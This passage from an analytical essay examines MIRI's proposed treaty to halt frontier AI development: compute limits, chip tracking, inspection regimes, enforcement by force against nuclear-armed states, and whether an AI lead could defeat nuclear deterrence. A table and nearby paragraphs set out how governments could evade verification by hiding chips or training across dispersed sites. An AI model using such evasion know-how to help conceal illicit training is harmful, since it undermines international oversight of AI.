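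The rules on chips make the limits on training enforceable. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an illegal run on unmonitored hardware would be possible but very slow. Owners would keep their chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the council could cap total production so that no country built up a stockpile.

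Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. Those countries could still rent monitored computing power from members, unless the members chose stricter rules. The export limits give reluctant governments a reason to join, and the agreement also provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

Finally, governments would have to restrict research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification. This includes work on better training methods, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues think research bans are normally a bad idea but that this one is necessary. They also acknowledge that the whole agreement would give up some benefits of AI, cost the industry money, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and end the American lead.

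### What inspectors could find and what they could miss

Software is easy to hide, so verification starts with hardware. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines those processors require. This bottleneck is becoming less dependable as China's own supply chain grows.

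Inspectors would begin with the largest sites. They would monitor clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, and spend up to two years finding the rest. Each method they would use has gaps:

| Method | What it can detect | How a government could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, from their size, substations and heat | Use smaller sites, or buildings that look like something else |
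| Electricity monitoring | Unexplained demand at very large sites | Put chips in a plant that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter |
| Sales and factory records | Buyers of large numbers of chips, including secret state programmes that bought through normal channels | Smuggle chips or make them in an undeclared factory |
| Inspectors and cameras | Undeclared hardware or missing chips at a site they can enter | Keep the work at sites they don't know about |
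| Slow connections between chips, and repeats of declared computations | Training disguised as the ordinary running of a model | Tamper with the equipment, or find training methods that need less communication |
| Monitoring devices built into chips | A chip's location and use | Tamper with them, or keep using older chips that lack them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and secret research | Use a small, loyal and closely watched team |

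The methods partly cover one another's gaps. A state that hides chips in a smelter still has to buy them from someone, and inspectors could visit every smelter. But a large stock of chips is already missing from the records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If 1 per cent of the higher figure stayed hidden, those 10,000 chips could together perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day. A site of that size is about the smallest that intelligence agencies could probably find, so a state cheating carefully would spread the chips out. It would then need to train a model across many sites, which is why the agreement bans research into that kind of training.

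Inside a declared data centre, inspectors would have to tell training apart from inference (running a finished model). With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference did, so slow cables would prevent large training runs but still allow inference. Reliable monitoring devices on the chips would take another two to five years to develop. Until they exist, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be off.

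Military data centres are harder to inspect. The agreement allows less physical access at sensitive sites because armies don't want foreign inspectors near their computers, but a government would be most likely to put a secret project at those same sites.

If one country suspects a hidden site in another, it can request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. However, the council has to approve the inspection by consensus. Its first two members, China and the United States, are the countries most likely to suspect each other, and each could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. A veto would look suspicious, but the accuser would still have no evidence.

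Research is the hardest thing to check, because it can be done with a few people and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. The agreement would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person in a secret project has a 1 per cent chance a year of reporting it. The chance that at least one of n people does so is

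1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 87 per cent for a team of 200 but only 10 per cent for a team of ten. Whistleblowers could therefore be a strong check on a large secret data centre and a weak one on a small group looking for a better algorithm.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

Such a group could do a lot of damage to the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, a run of C operations carried out t years after signing would achieve as much as one of

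C × 3ᵗ

operations at the time of signing. The largest legal run would match a run of 10²⁵ after about two years and one of 10²⁶ after about four. GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10²⁵.

Hidden sites could shrink at the same rate. A project that needed 10,000 chips at first would need about 1,100 after two years and about 120 after four. Scher and colleagues think 10,000 chips in one place are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A few years of normal progress would therefore shrink a dangerous project from one that satellites can see to one whose detection depends on informants and sales records.

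Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the computation required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A similar advance could make the limit obsolete before the council meets.

The agreement would rely mainly on its research ban to slow improvement in how much ability developers can get from the same amount of computation. If the ban cut that improvement from threefold a year to 1.3-fold (an invented figure), a hundredfold gain would take more than seventeen years instead of about four. The technical body would also test legally trained models to see whether the same amount of computation was producing more ability. If it was, the body's director could immediately lower the limits on computation for thirty days, but keeping them lower after that would require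 the council's approval.

Lowering the limit on computation can't offset better algorithms indefinitely. Scher and colleagues accept that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. So a limit on computation can delay superintelligence for a long time only if the ban on research mostly works.

The use of finished models has become a more urgent problem since the August 2025 proposal. It left companies free to run existing AIs because it was not yet obvious that these could do much to advance AI research. The proposal warned that once an AI could do a large part of that research, governments would have to control how people used it as well as how they trained it, which would need much more invasive inspection. Amodei's account of AI speeding up its own development suggests that this shift is already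 under way. Under an agreement signed now, it would no longer be enough to use slow cables to prevent training while allowing inference. Inspectors would also need to tell whether a model in a declared data centre was writing accounting software or designing its successor.

### The Baruch Plan and the INF Treaty

Nuclear arms control provides one precedent that failed and several that worked for a time. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations in June 1946. It would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority with the power to inspect every country, and barred permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the punishment of a violator. The United States meant to keep its bombs until these controls were working. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed destroying the bombs first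 and settling inspection afterwards. The American plan won a vote in the UN's atomic energy commission that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The MIRI agreement avoids the worst problems of the Baruch Plan. Nobody yet has a superintelligence to keep in reserve while others submit to inspection, and the two leading powers would stop at the same time. Each would also keep a veto, which the Soviet Union would have lost under the plan.

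Beijing could still see a resemblance to 1946, when the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. Both countries could keep using their existing models, but the best of those are American, so China would be agreeing to stop while behind and to let American inspectors into its data centres. The United States would be giving up its chance to extend a lead it had paid for. The asymmetry is smaller than in 1946, but it could grow if negotiations take years.

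Inspection worked much better under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed nearly 2,700 by 1991. Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a plant in Utah, and American inspectors did the same at Votkinsk in Russia. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray some of them. Two governments with thousands of warheads aimed at each other accepted these inspections for thirteen years. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of having developed and built a banned missile after the inspections ended.

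The INF Treaty shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspection, and that it can give them confidence while it lasts. But its inspectors had an easier job, because they could identify missiles by length and weight without entering the factory. From the gate, a data centre doing permitted work looks the same as one training a forbidden model. The INF Treaty could also tolerate some cheating, because a dozen hidden missiles would have mattered little beside the thousands of other weapons on both sides. If superintelligence would be decisive, a single successful project would matter enormously, so AI inspectors would have to do better than the INF inspectors at a harder task.

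### Enforcing the halt against a nuclear power

Inspections cannot stop a government that openly breaks the rules. Yudkowsky addressed this problem in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME in March 2023. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He argued that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should be willing to accept some risk of one to enforce the ban.

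Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares put the idea into treaty language in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The draft has the same limits on computation as Scher and colleagues' agreement and nearly the same article on force. Under both texts, a member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians, explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop when the threat is over. It may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government.

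This is much more restrained than the TIME article, and it no longer ranks extinction against nuclear war. But the article on force does not distinguish between violators with and without nuclear weapons, so the risk that Yudkowsky openly accepted in 2023 remains.

The two texts differ more over who judges compliance. The book's draft has a fifteen-member council, with permanent seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, that can order an inspection by majority vote. In Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China would each have a veto, even over a finding that they had broken the rules themselves. Other countries would see the larger council as having more authority, but the United States and China would probably be less willing to submit to it. Under both texts, a member can attack first, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

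Readers of the TIME article quickly objected that a treaty enforced by bombing nuclear powers would bring back the danger it was meant to remove. If China expelled inspectors and began a forbidden training run, the United States would have to let it continue or attack a nuclear power, the same choice it would face without a treaty. The treaty might even make it harder to back down, because the United States would have promised to act.

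Several details of the agreement strengthen this objection. Both texts treat any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A training run a third the size of DeepSeek-V3's could therefore give another state legal grounds for an attack, although the attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate. Members also promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action or regard it as aggression. This promise matters most when the target is a small state whose allies have signed. A government that has broken the treaty has little reason to keep the promise, and one that never joined didn't make it. A reader of a forum copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* wrote that he knew of no treaty that allowed force against a country outside it unless that country had attacked first. He noted that Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, often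 cited as a precedent, was unlawful.

Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet attack, the 2025 airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. None of those targets had nuclear weapons. They also cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb. Sanctions did not stop its programme. Judging by these cases, governments are willing to use force to keep a country from getting a dangerous technology, but become much more cautious once it can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

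There might also be very little time to respond. A country with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, and a run a hundred times larger would take about twelve days. The agreement requires a year's notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains open to attack if it later tries to build superintelligence. A great power that wanted to leave would probably ignore these terms. Scher and colleagues discuss stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. If such switches were reliable, a government could stop a run without firing a missile. Destroying the chips would give everyone even more warning, since rebuilding the industry might take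 a decade or more, but the world would also lose the legitimate uses of AI. Without measures like these, the last resort against a great power is much the same threat of sabotage as in MAIM.

Yudkowsky replies that the force behind a treaty is less likely to be used, because everyone can see when it would apply and how to avoid it. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) compares it to tax law, which ultimately rests on violence but rarely leads to any, because people know they can avoid it by paying. He considers a hard case in which North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear weapons, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He says the great powers should explain that they are terrified and will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear strike, since that would also bring about its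 own end, but he thinks the attack should go ahead despite that possibility.

He has ruled out nuclear enforcement. On a podcast in early 2023, he imagined a future treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons against a violator. He later withdrew the remark, apologised and said conventional weapons would be enough. When a reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* quoted the remark against him, the reply in the comments quoted his retraction.

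Nuclear deterrence is more likely to work if the great powers have agreed to the limits. Without an agreement, the United States and China each have reason to fear the other's project, but under one, most potential violators would be weaker states facing both powers together. The threat would come before anyone had built the data centre, so it would be meant to deter a state from building rather than compel it to stop. Inspectors would also give both sides some shared facts about what was happening.

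A simple comparison shows what the reply has to establish. Let v be the chance that a nuclear-armed state breaks the agreement and refuses to stop, f the chance that others then attack it, and a the chance of a similar attack if there is no agreement. If an attack is equally likely to lead to nuclear war in both cases, the agreement makes nuclear war less likely whenever

v × f < a.

If v is 10 per cent and f is 50 per cent, the chance of an attack is 5 per cent, so the agreement would be safer than a race with a 20 per cent chance of one. A treaty can therefore include an alarming threat and still reduce the overall danger. But v could rise over the decades that the agreement has to last, and it would rise faster if a new government in Washington or Beijing stopped believing that superintelligence was dangerous.

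Clear warnings help only if they reach the person who decides. Yudkowsky gives the example of Hitler, who he says read Britain's warnings over Poland without diplomats to interpret them and mistook their polite language for weakness. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* replied that Hitler did have an adviser on Britain, his foreign minister Joachim von Ribbentrop, who assured him that the British were bluffing. If that is right, plainer language might not have been enough. A ruler whose officials are afraid to contradict him could misjudge a threat over a data centre in the same way, although inspectors and a direct line between leaders would make this less likely.

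The reply seems persuasive for North Korea but much less so for China or the United States. The agreement's best protection against a violation by either of them is that the other would resume its own project, leaving the violator in a race and without whatever safety the halt had provided. That prospect gives a government good reason to comply if it fears superintelligence, but little reason if it expects to win the race.

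### Why MIRI turned to treaties

MIRI once hoped to work out how to align an AI well enough for somebody to use it in a pivotal act, and now campaigns for a treaty. Its own explanations for the change don't support the idea that the danger of nuclear retaliation caused it.

In 2024, MIRI gave several reasons for its new strategy, none of which involved nuclear weapons. In January, its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* said that the release of ChatGPT had opened up discussion of extinction, including among policymakers, and that this offered "a glimmer of hope". MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explained that the organisation had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) repeated that progress had been far too slow to prevent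 disaster, and that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research.

Yudkowsky gives a similar account. When he withdrew the podcast remark, he explained that he had seen no hope for any such policy when he made it, because he had not yet seen how people would respond to the podcast. In the 2021 chat, he had said that governments could not stop the next project unless they were willing to start nuclear wars, and he took this as a reason to give up on governments. By 2023, he had changed his view of what governments might agree to. He still accepted the nuclear risk, and in his TIME article he asked governments to accept it too.

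Nuclear danger appears in MIRI's later work as a further argument for a halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists war between great powers among the main risks of advanced AI, along with loss of control, misuse and permanent authoritarian rule. By then MIRI had been campaigning for a halt for more than a year.

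## Whether nuclear-armed states would attack or retaliate over AI

The great-power war that Barnett and Scher fear would require a government willing to start it, and governments very rarely attack nuclear-armed rivals. But a government too cautious to attack a rival's AI project might still be angry or frightened enough to retaliate for the loss of its own, so evidence about one decision is only partial evidence about the other.

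### Fear of decline and promises that nobody can enforce

Political scientists commonly explain preventive war by a coming shift in power and the lack of anyone to enforce promises between states. In an invented example, two states share something worth 100. If they fought over it today, each would have an even chance of winning it all and would lose 10 in the fighting, so war is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each. They split it equally, so each gets 50. But one state will soon grow so strong that the other's chance of winning will fall to 10 per cent. War will then be worth 10 − 10 = 0 to the weaker state, so the stronger one can take everything without meeting resistance. The declining state therefore attacks now, because war is worth 40 to it today and waiting would leave it with nothing.

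Both states would do better if the rising state promised to keep sharing equally, but it will have no reason to honor that promise once it is strong, and the declining state can foresee this. Patell and Guest cite a classic example by the political scientist Robert Powell in which bargaining collapses for this reason even though both sides have complete information, so better intelligence would not prevent the war.

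They think AI makes such promises harder to believe in two ways. A penalty that looks severe today, such as forfeited money or a ruined reputation, may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Intentions can also change. A president who sincerely promises restraint will eventually leave office, and may change their mind before then once dominance is within reach.

Nuclear weapons change the example by making war more destructive. If each side would lose 60 by fighting, attacking today is worth 50 − 60 = −10, and the declining state does better to wait, even though it will lose the whole prize. It would attack only if it expected waiting to lead to something worse than that, such as conquest or destruction. Fear of falling behind economically therefore isn't enough to explain an attack on a nuclear power.

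### What a government would have to believe

To justify attacking an American AI project, a Chinese government would have to believe several doubtful things. Patell and Guest list three: that AI can make one state dominant, that the United States is on course to achieve this, and that it would use its dominance to threaten China's survival. If Chinese leaders gave each an even chance, assuming the ones before it were true, the probability of all three would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. In the comparison used earlier for the Manhattan Trap, an attack with a 40 per cent chance of stopping the project would then make sense only if the risk of nuclear war was below 5 per cent. Chinese leaders might also expect any American advantage to be temporary, which would be a reason to wait instead of attacking.

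Rival states might not want the project to stop, as Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, points out in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). China could let American laboratories make the discoveries, steal what it needed, and expect to put the technology to better use. An attack would be counterproductive under that strategy. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI built by a private laboratory, although the military researchers who saw AlphaGo as an extension of American power apparently had no such doubts.

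The most systematic assessment is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), which examines three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

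The later version's framework, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, has four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. Pressure to attack is greatest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. The pressure falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces.

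Even if Chinese leaders have the most dramatic expectations of AGI, they have reason not to attack an American project, because the attack might fail and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. RAND's warning applies to leaders who think they can use force and still avoid a general war "that could guarantee the same fate". Few people could be confident of avoiding such a war after attacking the United States. Like Frelinger and Mueller, RAND also recommends making data centres more resilient.

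The finding about monopolies bears more directly on pivotal acts, because a pivotal act is an attack by the holder of a monopoly to preserve it. That actor would be better placed than a laggard on nearly every variable. It would know what AGI can do because it had one, it would probably have the best means of sabotage, and it might believe, rightly or wrongly, that it could block retaliation. If Burdette and Demelash are right, people who raise the nuclear objection should worry less about a desperate rival bombing the leader and more about the leader deciding that it can safely disable everyone else.

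Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view of the present for different reasons. They doubt policymakers will act on the threat of superintelligence, since many will dismiss it as science fiction, and find it "hard to imagine" either superpower going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But they think a government might risk nuclear war rather than let its rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI rapidly builds a better one.

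Disbelief in an intelligence explosion may not protect against attack for much longer. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents are arguably already an early stage of one, and they quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan is far from a war plan, but Chinese analysts can read it too. In a set of RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive American response, even though it would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercises are weak evidence about what presidents would do, but they suggest that advisers can give quite different advice on the same facts depending on what they believe about AI.

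This creates a problem for anyone who wants governments to take superintelligence seriously. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that informing leaders about powerful AI could make them more willing to attack, but that not informing them seems crazy. MIRI's campaign for a treaty faces the same difficulty, because a government it convinces has a stronger reason both to negotiate a halt and to use force if negotiations fail. Mueller advises the leader in the race not to oversell what AGI could do militarily, but he admits that companies seeking investment have a louder voice than the government and every reason to oversell it.

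### Attacks on states without nuclear weapons

The United States had its best opportunity for preventive war between 1945 and August 1949, when it was the only nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, though much of his writing at the time urged threatening war to make Moscow accept international control of the bomb. Some American officers also wanted to strike, but their government never adopted the idea. In May 1949 a military committee reported that the planned atomic offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and the Red Army could still have overrun much of western Europe. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested a war to compel peace in August 1950, the Truman administration disowned him.

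So a state may let a hostile rival catch up even when the rival has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But American leaders expected to lose a monopoly and become one of two equals. A state that expected to lose its deterrent altogether would have far more to fear, so the American decision is weak evidence of how it would act.

China's nuclear programme was a more tempting target. The Kennedy administration considered crippling it, and in July 1963 the diplomat Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest. In September 1964, Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month. A State Department study had concluded that a few Chinese weapons would not greatly change the balance of power and that bombing would probably only delay the programme. Both findings were reasons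 to wait, and they correspond to two of RAND's variables, the size of the shift in power and the effectiveness of force. If the study had predicted that China would soon be able to disarm the United States, the decision might have been different.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran, so Israel ran little risk of serious retaliation. Iraq then put many more people and much more money into a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991. A government whose AI project had been bombed might likewise decide that it needed one more than ever and hide the next one better.

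Stuxnet, which most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, shows how sabotage can avoid a military response. The worm made Iranian centrifuges fail while their operators' screens displayed normal readings, and Iran did not respond with force. Iran may have retaliated by other means, since American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with a campaign against US banks. The case is encouraging for someone who wants to slow a project quietly, but less so for a pivotal act, because the damage was temporary and Iran went on to build more centrifuges.

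The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 were much larger. Israel began bombing in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later by striking the enrichment sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving warning. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in 2026. Later that year Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judged that the efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it bargain away its programme had "not thus far succeeded". After the 2025 strikes, inspectors could no longer account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, which Iran might have moved beforehand. An AI model's weights would be even easier to move, and they could also be copied.

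Osirak and the Iranian cases make it plausible that a government would use force to stop a dangerous technology, even repeatedly and with doubtful results. But none of the targets could destroy the attacker's cities, so these cases are evidence only of how states treat weaker opponents.

### Confrontations between nuclear-armed states

Rendall and colleagues base their warning on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. McNamara told Kennedy during the crisis that the missiles did not change the strategic balance. If he was right, the United States risked nuclear war over something less than a decisive advantage, and it might take a larger risk over AI.

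On the other hand, Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, which gave both governments time, and then made a deal that included a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. When a Soviet crew shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba and killed its pilot, he did not retaliate. He also had photographs of the Soviet missiles, which were in Cuba, outside the Soviet Union. Evidence of an intelligence explosion would be much harder to photograph, and the computers running it would be on the rival's own soil.

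The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 is a lesser-known but closer parallel to an attack on an AI programme. In March, Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the Ussuri River, and dozens died. That August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if the Soviet Union struck China's nuclear facilities. China had tested a bomb five years earlier but still had only a small arsenal, so Moscow was considering an attack on a weaker nuclear power to stop it from growing stronger. The attack never came, and the two governments opened talks in the autumn. It is uncertain whether Soviet leaders seriously intended to attack, but the inquiry makes it harder to assume that a small arsenal rules out such an attack.

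In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India launched airstrikes that, according to Perry World House, reached deep inside Pakistan. Pakistan responded with aircraft, drones and missiles, and the fighting stopped after four days without either state using its nuclear weapons. The conflict is good evidence that a nuclear-armed state can absorb conventional attacks on its homeland and respond conventionally. But India was not trying to permanently deprive Pakistan of something its government considered vital, so the conflict is poor evidence of how a state would respond to that. Some Indian strikes hit air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and the fighting might have gone differently if it had continued.

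It is tempting to conclude from such cases that nuclear retaliation is very unlikely, but there are too few of them to rule out a substantial risk. Suppose there have been ten comparable attacks on nuclear-armed states, all without nuclear retaliation. If the true chance of retaliation each time is x, the chance of seeing none in ten is

(1 − x)¹⁰,

which stays above 5 per cent until x reaches about 26 per cent. So even ten peaceful outcomes would be compatible with a one in four risk for each attack. Most people would put the figure far lower, because they know why the governments held back, and those reasons are what a pivotal act might remove.

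### How a government would classify a disabling act

A government that finds its AI projects failing has to decide what kind of act it has suffered. If it considers the act a cyber intrusion, it will probably expel diplomats or hack back, since governments routinely spy on one another's computers. If it considers the act an armed attack, it can claim a right of self-defence under the United Nations Charter and may fire missiles. If it sees a threat to its nuclear command, it may fear that it will soon be unable to retaliate.

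Physical damage is some guide to whether an act counts as an armed attack. Stealing a model's weights looks like espionage, and blowing up a data centre is plainly an armed attack. Destroying one by tampering with its cooling system falls in between, and governments have not agreed on how much damage a cyberattack must do before it counts as armed. Kreps and colleagues include Mueller's judgement that some attacks are too limited or ambiguous to carry much nuclear risk, but that neither the attacker nor the government under attack can be certain in advance where the threshold lies.

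In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, raise the same problem for AI. They ask how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be, and whether companies and scientists become lawful targets if an army depends on their AI. They do not claim to know, but they expect the answer to depend on how integral AI is to the victim's military. They warn that a gap of only several months between two countries' AI might become important enough to provoke strikes. They also think AI could let a minor crisis turn into a major war without the usual intermediate stages of escalation.

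Their point about military dependence suggests the danger will grow. Rendall and colleagues fear a race will encourage states to automate parts of their nuclear decision-making, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system. If a government uses AI to interpret early-warning data, sabotage that disables every large AI system also blinds part of its nuclear command, even if the saboteur wanted only to stop research. To spare the military systems, the saboteur would have to know which chips they run on, and a government is unlikely to share that information with a foreign laboratory.

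The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review named attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might bring a nuclear response, and Russian doctrine contains a similar condition. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. If it keeps that promise, it would not respond to even a conventional bombing of its data centres with a nuclear strike, which considerably weakens the objection that such an attack would risk nuclear war. But American planners have long doubted that China would keep the promise if an attack threatened its nuclear arsenal.

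The war in Ukraine offers some reassurance, since attacks on Russia's nuclear forces have not led to nuclear war. Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 and destroyed several long-range bombers in June 2025, and Russia replied with conventional weapons. But Russia kept its submarines, its land-based missiles, and most of its radars and bombers, and it knew who was attacking. A pivotal act might disable systems across a whole country at once, and its victims might not know who was responsible.

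Generous and colleagues also worry about attributing attacks. Satellites can detect missile launches, and forensic scientists can help trace a nuclear weapon to its source, so a nuclear attacker cannot expect to stay hidden. A sophisticated cyberattack may be very difficult to trace, and the attacker could use AI-generated disinformation to mislead investigators. Attribution also emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Saboteurs who expect to remain anonymous have less reason to fear retaliation, so they are more tempted to attack. The victim may blame whichever rival it already suspects.

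Mueller notes, however, that attacks subtle enough to hide may also have limited effects. The leader might conceal a few ruined training runs, but a pivotal act has to keep working for years, and everyone will notice that nobody can build a large AI system any more. If only one country's AI survives, the victims will need little forensic evidence to blame that country.

Their most likely response is probably an attack on that surviving AI. Mueller compares a state losing the race to a chess player willing to trade a rook for the opponent's queen, and a state that has already lost its rook would have even less to lose. A conventional missile strike on the leader's data centres would seem proportionate to the victim but intolerable to the leader, which would then have to decide how to respond to an attack on its own territory. Nuclear war might begin several steps after the pivotal act, with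 each government believing it had only responded to the last attack.

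## Whether a large AI lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A government can take those last steps to nuclear war only if its missiles still work. If an AI lead allowed one country to destroy, intercept or paralyse another's nuclear forces, it could shut down rival AI projects with much less to fear, and the nuclear objection to a pivotal act would be much weaker. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large enough lead could give a country this power by the mid-2030s. James Fearon reaches the opposite conclusion in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (in Kreps et al., 2025). Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, also expect deterrence to survive, though they are less sure. They explain their reasoning in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*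 (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) and at length on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

An attacker could escape retaliation by destroying every enemy weapon before launch, by shooting down whatever survived, or by stopping the order to fire. It would probably try to combine these methods.

### Pimpale's argument from cost

Pimpale, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the high price of missile defense has protected nuclear arsenals more than the laws of physics have. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, a Cold War measure of how much one side must spend to cancel out each weapon the other side adds. In his illustration, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defending country runs out of money first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and a missile still cost $1 million, stopping a missile would cost less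 than building one.

Pimpale states his assumptions most clearly in a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* He imagines the years 2032 to 2038, after AI has kept improving at about its recent pace and either the United States or China is well ahead. The leader's AIs need not be superintelligent, but they do most programming and routine office work, help to design hardware, and work around the clock. Robots need not have improved. He estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would take two to five years to build the necessary forces. He considers what would be technically possible and mostly leaves aside whether a government would dare to try it.

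The AI in this scenario may arrive sooner than he expects. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. But earlier AI would not bring forward the factories and launch sites by the same number of years.

Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, as evidence that costs could fall. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. Most of this is desk work that AI might do. Parts could become cheaper too. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

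These accounts support a smaller saving than the tenfold one he predicts. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies would still pay the other 31 to 51 per cent of their costs, so their spending would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would require production costs to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths as well. Even then, the interceptor in his illustration would cost $1 million, the same as the missile, so a shield would suit only a country that could comfortably outspend its rival.

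### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

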